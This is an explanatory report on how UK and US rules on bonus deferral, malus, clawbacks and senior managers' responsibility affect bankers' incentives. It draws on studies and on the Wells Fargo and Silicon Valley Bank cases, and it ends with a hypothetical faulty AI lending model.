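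The second experiment also included a group condition, in which participants received a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. Participants took less risk in this condition, even though they were still competing with their peers. Double liability likewise tied a president's losses to the fate of the whole bank.

Because the researchers set the pay terms, they could observe how people respond to malus when everything else about the job stays the same. But no employer could rewrite the contract to restore the old incentives, which is the response that worries Hoffmann and colleagues. The experiment's cap was also stricter than the EU rule, because it limited the participant's total bonus and total pay rather than only the ratio of bonus to fixed pay. Participants also did not have to wait seven years for their money or wonder whether a bank would ever notice the loss.

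### How six banks adjusted pay

Sakalauskaite and Harris had access to confidential reports on the pay of material risk takers at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019. The reports did not name people, so the researchers matched individuals from year to year by job title, department and location. They were able to match about 60% of the records.

About a third of the people in the study had bonuses above 100% of fixed pay, so the bonus cap's higher limit of 200% was what mattered at most of the banks. Only about 4% of people were near that limit, with bonuses above 175%. In the next year, their fixed pay grew by about 5 percentage points more than that of colleagues with bonuses between 100% and 175%, but their total pay grew at about the same rate.

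The banks mostly made up the difference with role-based allowances, which are fixed payments tied to a particular job, rather than with higher salaries. The cap therefore moved some pay into a form that malus could not reduce, without lowering the recipients' total pay. Since few people were close to the limit, the effect on the banks' total costs was probably small.

The end of the cap had the opposite effect, at least for chief executives and finance directors. ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) describes the pay policies that banks put to shareholders that spring. Barclays raised the maximum variable pay of its executive directors from 233% to 800% of salary and cut their fixed pay by nearly half. Standard Chartered raised its maximum from 220% to 760%, and HSBC made a similar change. NatWest kept its bonuses within the old limit of twice fixed pay.

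The regulators hope that shorter deferral will encourage banks to shift more pay into bonuses, so that malus can apply to a larger share of pay. The shift would have to be large to make up for the faster payments. A senior manager with a regular bonus of £1 million under the 2016 schedule would need one of about £2.2 million under the 2025 schedule to have as much unpaid bonus at risk.

In 2016, the minimum deferral period rose to five or seven years for some material risk takers and stayed at three for others in the same banks. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared the two groups before and after the change and found that total pay rose by about 3% more for those with longer deferral.

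This looks like compensation for a less attractive bonus, though it is more than the delay alone would justify. At a discount rate of 4%, spreading a deferred bonus over five yearly instalments instead of three reduces its value by about 3.5%. For someone whose bonus equals their fixed pay, and who has half of the bonus deferred, that is less than 1% of total pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris suggest that the rest may compensate for the added risk of losing the money.

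The finding is not very secure. The people with longer deferral were more senior, and the researchers could not see who had been promoted. Among people who had started with three-year deferral, those who moved to five years did not gain significantly more than those who stayed at three. The Senior Managers Regime also began in 2016, and banks may have paid people more for taking on personal responsibility. That cannot fully explain the finding, because pay also rose faster for the five-year group, whom the regime's senior manager rules did not cover.

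Banks also responded by deferring a smaller share of the bonus. They had been deferring more than the rules required for their most senior people, and they reduced the excess when the deferral period became longer. Among the 31 people with seven-year deferral whom the study could follow throughout, the average deferred share fell from 70% of the bonus in 2015 to 64% in 2016. This offset only a little of the rule's effect, because deferring 64% for an average of five years still puts much more at risk than deferring 70% for two or three.

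When the PRA and FCA proposed shorter deferral, they cited this study as evidence that long deferral shifts pay from bonuses to salaries. The study supports that claim for the bonus cap, but not for deferral. The ratio of bonuses to fixed pay fell in 2016 for people with longer deferral, but it fell about as much for everyone else. The PRA also relied on its own evaluation of the rules, which may contain better evidence on this point.

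### Effects on bank risk

Sakalauskaite and Harris did not try to measure whether the rules made banks safer. Other regulations were changing at the same time, the study had no comparable group of banks without the rules, and any benefit from longer deferral might take years to appear.

The most favourable evidence comes from Kleymenova and Tuna's *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), which studied the introduction of the Remuneration Code by comparing UK banks with non-financial companies and with banks in other countries. According to Sakalauskaite and Harris's summary, banks under the Code became less exposed to systemic risk, the danger that many financial institutions get into trouble together, and contributed less to it.

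Those comparisons address some other explanations, since a general recovery in the British economy would also have helped other British companies, and a worldwide change in banking would have affected banks elsewhere. But the comparisons cannot rule out something that affected only UK banks in the same years. One possible cause is the bank levy, a tax on bank borrowing that the UK introduced in 2011. The Code also introduced deferral, malus and payment in shares together, so the study does not show which of them mattered. Still, the study measures risk, which makes it more relevant to the question than the studies of pay.

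Sakalauskaite and Harris also cite a 2020 study by Cerasi and colleagues, who compared countries that adopted the 2009 international standards with countries that did not. They found some evidence that bank chief executives' pay became more closely linked to risk where the standards applied. This suggests that the rules changed contracts in the intended direction, but not necessarily that they changed anyone's behaviour.

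Evidence on the EU's bonus cap is less encouraging. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner compared bank executives whose bonuses had exceeded the new limit before 2014 with those whose bonuses had not. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka summarise the results in *Does the bonus cap work?*. The affected executives' fixed pay rose enough to keep their total pay unchanged. Banks did not lose their best executives, and chief executive departures increased only at banks that were performing poorly. But the banks' risk-adjusted performance worsened after the cap was introduced.

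That last result is hard to interpret because risk-adjusted performance can fall when a bank takes more risk or when it earns less from the risks it takes. Colonnello and colleagues' results do not show that the cap made executives more reckless. Executives could instead have tried less hard because a good year brought a smaller reward, much as the cap seemed to reduce effort in the first laboratory experiment. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka conclude that no study of real banks has clearly identified how the cap affected individual risk-taking, and they find little support for the view that the cap reduced it.

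The 2025 change will be hard to study for similar reasons. The new minimum applies to all banks that must defer bonuses, and researchers can observe only one overall level of risk at each bank. Some banks may voluntarily keep longer deferral, but they are probably the ones that were already more cautious.

### How often banks cut senior managers' bonuses

These calculations hold only if banks use malus when they should. The PRA's information on this is partial but discouraging. Its staff looked at risk events after which a bank had used malus against at least one employee, and in 80% of them the bank did not cut any senior manager's pay. The PRA and FCA did not publish the number of such events, the amount of money banks withheld, or the number of other events that led to no malus.

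Some of those senior managers may have done nothing wrong, since a trader can hide a position from a competent boss. But the PRA had already told banks in its guidance to consider the pay of relevant managers as well as the people directly to blame, and its supervisors found little evidence that banks did so consistently.

The 2025 reforms turned that guidance into a rule. After a risk event, a bank must now consider adjusting the bonuses of material risk takers whom it could reasonably hold responsible because of their role or seniority. The PRA also expects banks to consider a cut when someone broke the bank's risk limits without causing a loss. This is closer to punishing the act than the outcome, and it could make penalties more frequent. Banks still have considerable discretion under the rule. Several respondents asked what would count as a reasonable adjustment, or when a bank should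 make one, but the PRA and FCA declined to issue more guidance because banks' businesses differ so much.

How often banks cancel deferred bonuses matters about as much as how long they defer them. Suppose banks cancel all of a senior manager's unpaid bonuses after one failure in five, a generous assumption because the PRA's figure excludes events that led to no malus. With £3 million at risk under the 2016 schedule, the manager's expected loss after a failure is £600,000. With £1.17 million at risk under the 2025 schedule, banks would have to cancel the bonuses after about half of all failures to produce the same expected loss.

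## Clawbacks in the United States

UK regulators concentrate on bonuses that banks have not yet paid, partly to avoid having to recover money from former employees. US federal law relies more on recovering pay that executives have already received. Since late 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges, including AI companies, have had to recover some executive pay if they correct errors in their published accounts that had inflated it. The rule does not apply when a company ruins itself without making such an error.

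### Three federal laws

Congress passed the oldest of the three laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304 of the Act applies when misconduct leads a company to restate, or correct, its published accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay all the bonuses and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty figures, plus any profit they made from selling the company's shares in those months. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can enforce the section.

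An executive may have to return pay because of someone else's misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused Jenkins of taking part in the company's fraud.

Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the 2008 crisis, covers more people than section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and has an automatic trigger. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Highly Anticipated Clawback Rules* contrasts section 954's "no-fault" recovery with section 304, which requires misconduct. Under section 954, the company itself must recover the money, and a stock exchange can delist the company if it doesn't.

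The SEC took 12 years to put section 954 into effect. It proposed a rule in 2015, reopened the comment period in 2021 and again in 2022 (Center On Executive Compensation, *SEC Once Again Reopens Comment Period for Clawback Proposal*), and adopted Rule 10D-1 that October. Many companies had written their own clawback policies in the meantime. The SEC estimated that about 23% of the companies that file reports with it had disclosed one in 2015 (Covington, *SEC Proposes Rules on Clawback Policies*, 2015). These policies commonly covered only a few executives, applied only in cases of misconduct and let the company decide whether to pursue the money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Proposes Compensation Clawback Rules*, 2015).

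In Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress told six agencies to write a joint rule against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion of assets. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and a much more detailed one in 2016. The SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016) introduces the second version, which resembled the UK rules. Senior executives at the largest banks would have waited four years for 60% of their incentive pay, and banks would have needed the power to claw pay back for seven years after that. The agencies never adopted either version.

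| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 304 | Dodd-Frank, section 954 and Rule 10D-1 | Dodd-Frank, section 956 (2016 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for clawback | A restatement that results from misconduct | Any restatement | Fraud, misrepresentation or seriously harmful misconduct |
| Persons covered | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Current and former executive officers | Senior executives and significant risk-takers at institutions with $50 billion or more |
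| Look-back | 12 months after the faulty accounts came out | Three financial years before the restatement | Seven years after the pay vests |
| Amount | All incentive pay, plus profits on share sales | The excess over what the correct figures would have earned | Some or all of the incentive pay |
| Who enforces | The SEC | The company, which risks delisting | The bank, under its regulator's supervision |
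| Position in late 2026 | In force | In force | No final rule |

### A bonus recalculated

Suppose a chief executive's contract provides a bonus of $1 million if the year's profit reaches $100 million, plus $50,000 for each further $1 million of profit. The company reports a profit of $120 million and pays a $2 million bonus. Two years later it finds that an accounts clerk recorded some sales in the wrong year, and it restates the profit as $106 million. The bonus should have been $1.3 million, so the company must recover $700,000. If the corrected profit were $99 million, it would have to recover the whole $2 million.

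The chief executive owes the money even if they supervised the accounts department very carefully. The company calculates the excess before tax, so an executive who paid 40% tax on $700,000 kept $420,000 but must return the full $700,000, and loses the difference unless the tax authorities give some relief. The company can skip recovery only in narrow cases, such as when collecting the money would cost more than the amount owed.

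Rule 10D-1 does not cover salary, or shares that an executive receives simply for staying in the job. Isakson noted that the 2015 proposal excluded these shares, and the SEC kept the exclusion in the final rule. A company can therefore reduce the amount subject to clawback by shifting executives' pay toward salary and these shares.

If the accounts clerk's error had been a fraud, section 304 would let the SEC demand the whole $2 million from the chief executive, as long as the company paid it within the 12-month window. This matters for deterrence because Rule 10D-1 recovers only the excess pay. Under Rule 10D-1 alone, a chief executive who deliberately inflates profit to gain $700,000, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, gains $630,000 on average and, apart from the tax, can never end up worse off than an honest one. The executive would expect to lose money from the fraud only if it also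 risked a section 304 claim, a fine or a prosecution.

### The ban on indemnities

Rule 10D-1 forbids a company to indemnify executives for the money it recovers from them. Without this ban, a company could collect the $700,000 and then reimburse the chief executive, leaving shareholders with the cost. Executives may buy insurance against a clawback, but the company may not pay the premiums. A federal appeals court reached a similar result for section 304 in 2010. It rejected a settlement in which DHB Industries, a maker of body armour, had promised to cover its former chief executive's liability to repay.

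The ban is stricter than most of the law on executive liability, which lets companies and their insurers cover much of what an executive owes. A board can weaken it by offering higher pay in advance to make up for the risk of a clawback.

### How often companies recover pay

Companies have rarely recovered pay under the rule. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026), 235 companies reported in 2025 that they had corrected an error in earlier accounts. Of these, 90 said the correction required them to check whether executives had been overpaid, and eight invoked their clawback policies. Another four had not finished the analysis. In 2024 there were 289 corrections and two clawbacks.

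A low number does not by itself show evasion, because some errors reduce reported profit and some companies do not tie bonuses to the figures they corrected. But the National Law Review notes that companies differ in how they evaluate and disclose these cases, so outsiders cannot easily tell a harmless correction from one that should have led to a clawback.

The rule's legal position was stable in early December 2026. On 13 November, the SEC proposed simplifying what companies must disclose about executive pay. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would change disclosure about clawbacks but would not amend Rule 10D-1. The proposal is not final, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that existing disclosure duties continue. If the SEC adopted the proposal in 2027, most companies would first have to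 comply in 2029. They would then report pay in detail for two executives instead of five or more, which would give outsiders less information for checking clawbacks.

A court could still narrow Rule 10D-1. Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) quotes the statute, which provides for recovery after a restatement due to "material noncompliance" with reporting requirements. The rule also covers corrections of errors that were not material to the original accounts, which is one possible ground for a challenge.

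### What companies did after adopting clawbacks

Most research on clawbacks concerns policies that companies adopted voluntarily before the rule. In *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013) compared American companies that adopted a clawback with similar companies that did not, before and after adoption. The adopters became less likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which often indicates massaged accounts. Their audit fees fell relative to what their size and complexity would predict, which suggests that auditors saw less risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to their profit announcements, as they would if they trusted the figures more.

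Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu found in 2012 that companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks restated their accounts less often. But their later study, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (2015), casts doubt on whether this reflected better conduct. A manager who needs another $5 million of profit can get it by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. If an auditor later rejects that assumption, the company may have to restate its accounts and recover the bonus. The manager can instead cancel $5 million of research. The accounts then correctly report a real saving, so no clawback can follow, even if the company needed the research.

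Chan and colleagues found that companies that adopted clawbacks managed their profits less through accounting adjustments and more through real business decisions, so the total amount of profit management did not fall. The shift was stronger at companies with good growth prospects and at those whose investors traded frequently. Profitability and share performance improved at first, but the gains later reversed. This is the most worrying result in the literature for anyone who hopes to use clawbacks against risk, because managers switched to decisions that the trigger did not cover.

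There is also some evidence linking clawbacks to lower risk. *Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (2023), by Babenko, Bennett, Bizjak and colleagues, found this association among large and medium-sized listed American companies, along with more conservative investment and financing. The two findings are compatible, since cutting research can both raise this year's profit and reduce risk. It is harder to establish whether shareholders or the public gained from the caution.

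Some research also finds that executives' pay rose after companies adopted clawbacks, as it appears to have done at UK banks when deferral periods became longer. If executives demand compensation for the chance of losing a bonus, shareholders pay for the clawback even in years when nobody uses it. The cost may still be worthwhile if the accounts become more reliable.

The effect of clawbacks is hard to isolate in all these studies because companies chose whether to adopt them. A board that adopts a clawback may also be hiring a stricter auditor or replacing its finance director. Matching adopters with similar companies removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Companies that adopted a policy because Rule 10D-1 required it may respond less, since their boards had not chosen to adopt one on their own.

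### Wells Fargo: pay and penalties by person

The largest recoveries from American bankers since the crisis followed a scandal at Wells Fargo that involved no restatement. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The fees on these accounts were tiny compared with the bank's annual profit of more than $20 billion, so they did not make its financial statements materially wrong. Section 304 therefore did not apply, and Rule 10D-1 would not have applied had it existed then.

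After regulators fined Wells Fargo in September 2016 and the scandal reached Congress, the bank's board acted under its own policies. It cancelled about $41 million of unvested shares held by John Stumpf, the chief executive, and $19 million held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the community bank where the misconduct occurred. In April 2017, when the independent directors reported the results of an investigation, they took back $28 million that Stumpf had already received and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's share options. In total, the board cut senior leaders' pay by more than $180 million.

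About four-fifths of what Stumpf and Tolstedt lost was in shares and options they had not yet cashed in. Only Stumpf's $28 million was a clawback in the strict sense.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, then pursued 11 individuals from 2020. Stumpf and two others settled immediately. The OCC announced charges against five more, seeking penalties of $500,000 to $25 million each. The table shows how these eight cases ended.

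| Person | Former position | Penalty sought in 2020 | Penalty ordered in January 2025 | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | Settled | – | $17.5 million and a ban |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the community bank | $25 million | – | $17 million and a ban |
| James Strother | General counsel | $5 million | – | $3.5 million |
| Hope Hardison | Chief administrative officer | Settled | – | $2.25 million |
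| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | Settled | – | $1.25 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Community bank risk officer | $5 million | $10 million and a ban | $0 |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko | Executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

Stumpf also paid the SEC a penalty of $2.5 million, and Tolstedt paid $3 million. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

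The last three people in the table contested the charges. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) ruled against them, finding, for example, that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the bank's incentive pay programme credibly. It fined the three a combined $18.5 million (regreport.info, *3 former Wells execs fined a combined $18.5M in penalties*, 2025), and they appealed. That April, under a new administration, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian and McLinko for a combined $150,000. In November it replaced Russ Anderson's ban and fine with a consent order (regreport.info, *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order*, 2025). That settlement required no payment and ended what American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* calls a "nearly decade-long quest".

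The three who held out longest paid less than 1% of the $18.5 million the OCC had ordered, while five more senior colleagues who settled earlier paid $41.5 million between them. The later settlements do not show that the three had done nothing wrong, and Julian and McLinko still accepted personal orders governing their conduct. But an executive who studied these cases would conclude that delay reduces the penalty. In the deterrence model, the chance of a penalty has to include the chance that it survives an appeal and a change of government.

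The board's cuts were larger and faster than the regulator's fines, and they rested on the board's own finding of fault. But directors must be willing to use that power. Wells Fargo's directors used it after the scandal became public, when they had strong reason to show that they were taking the scandal seriously.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a large loss and nothing to restate

Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, which came largely from technology companies, grew from about $50 billion in 2018 to almost $200 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds with fixed interest rates. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March 2023.

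Accounting rules allow a bank to record bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to hold them until they mature. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses therefore appeared in the notes to its accounts but did not reduce its reported profit. Because the bank did not have to restate its accounts, section 304 did not apply. Rule 10D-1 took effect only later that year, but it would not have applied either. The executives' unvested shares became worthless when the parent company went bankrupt, so there was nothing of value left to cancel.

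The only money left to recover was what the executives had already received. Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told* reports that Gregory Becker, the former chief executive, acknowledged in testimony that he received multimillion-dollar payouts and sold nearly $30 million of shares while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management. Daniel Beck, the chief financial officer, received a cash bonus of about $1.4 million for 2021, his largest ever. Even Becker's share sales come to less than 1% of the losses that a court later attributed to mismanagement.

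That ruling came in August 2026, in a dispute between the bank's former parent and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks. A trust acting for the parent's creditors wanted $1.71 billion that the parent had deposited at the bank. The FDIC replied that the parent owed more than that for the damage its officers had done. Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed with the FDIC after a 12-day trial (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*).

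The judge's findings, which Legge summarises in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*, support the view that pay contributed to the failure. Officers kept buying long-term bonds although they knew the bank was breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk, and this cost at least $4.52 billion. They did so to raise the parent's short-term earnings and share price, on which their pay depended. The judge also found that Beck was encouraged to continue because nothing was deducted from Beck's pay for weak risk management.

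This is more direct evidence of motive than the comparisons of share returns from 2008, although it concerns one bank. It also fits Bebchuk and Spamann's argument that tying a banker's pay to the share price can be part of the problem. But the officers had also lost heavily by the end, and the judge left open the possibility that they did not understand the danger, writing that they "either ignored or were unaware of these risks".

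### Proposals after the failure

Dodd-Frank already allowed the FDIC to recover two years' pay from executives who were substantially responsible for a company's failure, even without a restatement. This power applies only when the government uses a special procedure for winding up financial companies whose collapse would threaten the whole system, and it did not use that procedure for Silicon Valley Bank.

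President Biden asked Congress to extend the power to ordinary bank failures. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee voted 21 to 2 for the RECOUP Act, which would have let the FDIC recover pay from the two years before a failure. The full Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended in January 2025.

In May 2024 the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Housing Finance Agency also returned to section 956, approving the 2016 text for a new consultation. The National Credit Union Administration was expected to follow, and the SEC had put a rule on its agenda. The statute requires all six agencies to act together, but the Federal Reserve did not join. The proposal never appeared in the *Federal Register*, as Orrick (2025) notes, and in March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its staff's authority to publish it. Section 956 therefore still had no final rule, which Congress had required by April 2011.

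The 2016 text would have reached Silicon Valley Bank's executives more easily than Rule 10D-1, because it would have required banks to consider cutting unpaid bonuses after inappropriate risk-taking or a serious breach of their risk limits. But the sums would have been small. At a bank of that size, senior executives would have waited up to three years for half their incentive pay. About $470,000 of Beck's $1.4 million bonus for 2021 would still have been unpaid when the bank failed.

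### Suing the executives for the loss

The remaining route is an ordinary lawsuit for damages, which requires fault but not an accounting error. The FDIC is suing 17 former executives and directors, including Becker and Beck, for billions of dollars. In October 2025 a different judge, Noël Wise, refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025). The August 2026 judgment was against the parent's trust, so the parent's creditors bear its cost and no executive has to pay under it.

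The standard of care affects what conduct such lawsuits can cover. California's business judgment rule generally protects directors from liability for honest, informed decisions that turn out badly. Bloomberg's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reports that Judge Freeman held in February 2026 that the rule did not protect the bank's officers. The FDIC therefore had to prove only ordinary negligence by the officers in the dispute with the trust. Its separate lawsuit against individuals alleges gross negligence, which is harder to prove, and breaches of their duties to the bank.

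Even if the FDIC wins, the executives might pay little, because the indemnity ban in Rule 10D-1 does not cover damages claims. After Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, the FDIC sued three of its former executives for $900 million. They settled in 2011 for a package worth about $64 million. Insurers provided most of the cash. The executives gave up claims to retirement pay and bonuses, and together paid about $400,000 of their own money.

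## How the UK Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a bank must tell its regulators in advance which individual is responsible for each part of its business. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. In contrast, when the FDIC sues the former executives of a failed bank, it has to work out years later who was responsible for each decision.

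### Decisions that belonged to a committee

The regime grew out of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers that Parliament set up in 2012 after the scandal over rigged interest rates. The Commission concluded in its final report, in June 2013, that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. If a committee had approved a disastrous lending policy, each member could say the committee had made the decision.

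HBOS was the Commission's main example. The bank, a merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, had lent heavily to property companies and depended on short-term borrowing. It ran out of funding in 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over in January 2009 with taxpayers' support. The Commission held the chairman, Lord Stevenson, and two successive chief executives, James Crosby and Andy Hornby, mainly responsible. But the regulator had by then penalised only Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, whom it fined £500,000 and banned. HBOS had also lost large sums in divisions that Cummings did not run.

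Regulators vetted people for senior posts under the older Approved Persons Regime. In the Commission's view, that regime gave an illusion of control because nobody had defined what each approved person was responsible for. Parliament adopted most of the Commission's proposals for individuals in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013.

### From appointment to daily conduct

The process starts with pre-approval, which a bank normally needs from the regulators before it can appoint a chief executive, a finance director, a chief risk officer or the head of a major business area. The bank makes its own checks and then applies to the regulators, who have three months to decide whether the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that the regulator's median decision time fell from 62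 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later.

With the application, the bank submits a statement of responsibilities, which records what the manager will answer for. Regulators also publish a list of responsibilities that every bank must assign to someone, such as managing its capital. Each should go to the most senior person who manages that area, which makes it hard for a bank to choose someone junior to take the blame.

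The bank must also draw up a responsibilities map that sets out its reporting lines and shows how its senior managers' duties fit together. A supervisor can compare the map with the individual statements to find any activity that nobody is responsible for. Committees can still make decisions. For example, a credit committee may approve a lending policy, but the map identifies the person responsible for lending.

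Certification covers staff who rank below senior managers but could still do significant harm, such as traders, mortgage advisers and material risk takers. The bank must check every year that each one is fit for the job and issue a certificate, but they do not need approval from regulators.

Almost all staff, apart from those in ancillary jobs such as catering, must also follow conduct rules that require them to act with integrity and reasonable care, and to be open with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their area effectively, to make sure it complies with regulation, and to delegate only to suitable people whose work they then oversee. They must tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear.

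### What a regulator has to prove

The part of the regime that most directly addresses the HBOS problem is the duty of responsibility, which has applied since May 2016. To penalise a senior manager under it, the FCA or PRA must prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred; and
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

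The regulator has to prove each point to the civil standard, meaning that it is more likely true than not. The statement of responsibilities and the map usually make it much easier to prove who was in charge, but they help less with the other two points.

If a bank loses billions on a lawful bet, its managers are not liable under this duty unless the bank also broke a rule, though some rules are broad enough to cover poor risk management in general. Liability therefore depends on fault, unlike the double liability that New England's bank presidents faced.

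Regulators are supposed to judge whether a manager took reasonable steps without using hindsight, by asking what a competent manager in the same post would have done with the information available at the time. The PRA also considers how long the manager had been in the role, so someone who inherited a faulty system two weeks before it failed has a better defence than someone who had run it for two years.

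Regulators can also penalise managers who break a conduct rule themselves or are knowingly involved in the firm's breach. The duty of responsibility extends to managers who did nothing improper themselves but failed to manage the activities they were responsible for.

### The dropped burden of proof

Parliament's original rule for banks was harsher. Under the 2013 Act, if a regulator showed that a bank had broken a requirement in a manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, five months before the regime began, the government announced that it would drop this reversed burden of proof. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced it with the present duty.

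Ministers had decided to extend the regime to the whole financial industry, including thousands of small firms, and thought the reversed burden of proof would be disproportionate there. They also saw a risk of a human rights challenge, since a court might treat an unlimited fine as a criminal penalty, for which the accused is presumed innocent. Another worry was that managers would spend their time building files to defend themselves. Critics in Parliament suspected that the government had given in to lobbying by banks.

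Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said that moving the burden of proof from the manager to the regulator made little difference to the substance of the regime. That is true when the regulator has clear evidence, because it would win under either rule. The burden matters when records are missing or the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a bank kept no record of how its head of lending responded to a warning. The 2013 version would have required the head of lending to show that they acted on it, while the present law requires the regulator to show that they didn't.

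In the deterrence model, dropping the reversed burden of proof lowered the chance that a failure leads to a penalty. It also protected careful managers who kept poor records. The size of either effect is unknown because the reversed burden never applied to anyone.

### Fines, bans and insurance

A regulator can fine a senior manager any amount it considers appropriate, or publicly censure the manager instead. It can also suspend, restrict or withdraw the manager's approval, or ban the person from some or all work in regulated finance, for life if necessary. A manager who disagrees can take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the regulators.

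The FCA usually starts with a fine of between zero and 40% of the manager's income from the job during the breach, depending on how serious the misconduct was. It can then adjust the figure, for instance to make it a stronger deterrent. If a manager earned £1 million in that period and the FCA chose 20%, the fine would start at £200,000. Settling early would cut it by 30%, to £140,000. A ban could cost a manager with ten years left to work far more than the fine.

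FCA rules bar a firm from paying an FCA fine on an employee's behalf or arranging insurance against it, although the firm may cover the cost of the employee's legal defence. The American clawback rule contains a similar ban.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The 2013 Act also created a criminal offence, in force since March 2016, for senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the business was run, or failed to take steps they could have taken to stop it. They must also prove that the manager knew at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail, that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and that the decision caused the failure. The maximum sentence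 is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine.

Each of these elements narrows the offence. Banks usually fail for several reasons, such as bad loans followed by a run, so it may be hard to prove that one decision caused the failure. Anyone who sincerely believed the bank was safe is not guilty, because the offence requires knowledge of the risk. In the Silicon Valley Bank case, the judge left open whether officers had ignored the risks or been unaware of them. On the same facts, a UK jury could convict only an officer who knew of the risks. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right that most chief executives did not foresee the losses of 2008, the offence would have covered few of them.

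Under the duty of responsibility, a regulator can fine or ban a manager who should have seen a danger, without proving that the manager saw it.

### A lending model that goes wrong

Suppose a bank introduces an AI model in January to decide applications for personal loans. The model underestimates the living costs of people with irregular incomes. In April a monitoring report shows that these borrowers are missing payments twice as often as the bank expected. The head of retail banking receives the report, asks no questions and expands the scheme in June. By September, when the bank stops using the model, 20,000 customers have loans they cannot afford.

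DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* says that a senior manager who is accountable for a business area is also responsible for the use of AI in it. The head of retail banking would therefore be the first person to answer for an AI tool used in retail banking. The chief operations and risk functions also have duties covering technology systems, including AI, so one tool can fall under several managers' duties at once. The head of retail banking probably could not avoid responsibility by blaming the head of technology or risk, because each manager answers for their own area. PRA guidance on model risk adds that large banks should name a senior manager with overall responsibility for how they manage their models.

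| Manager | Steps that would help the manager's defence | Evidence that would help the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Head of retail banking | Required tests on different groups of borrowers before launch; set a level of missed payments at which lending must stop | Received the April report and expanded the scheme |
| Chief risk officer | Had an independent team check the model; reported its objections to the board | Accepted the developer's own tests; did not follow up missed payments |
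| Chief operations officer | Kept records of changes to the model; made sure staff could switch it off | Let staff change the model without approval; had no way to return to manual decisions |

The FCA would start with the bank's own breach. FCA rules require lenders to assess whether borrowers can afford their repayments, and the model did this badly for a whole group of applicants. If the bank had assessed the customers properly and they had then fallen behind because of a sudden recession, there might be no breach and no case against anyone.

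Whether the head of retail banking took reasonable steps would probably depend on the April report. If she or he had insisted on good tests before January, the FCA would struggle to prove fault in the first three months. After April, the FCA would have a strong case, because any competent manager would have asked why so many borrowers were missing payments. A manager could answer that question without understanding how the model works, and could use the same monitoring for a lending policy written by a committee.

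The useful evidence is mostly records from the time, such as minutes, test results and messages in which the manager questioned something. A policy document that nobody followed would carry little weight. Buying the model from an outside supplier would not transfer responsibility, though the contract would matter if it prevented the bank from testing the product properly.

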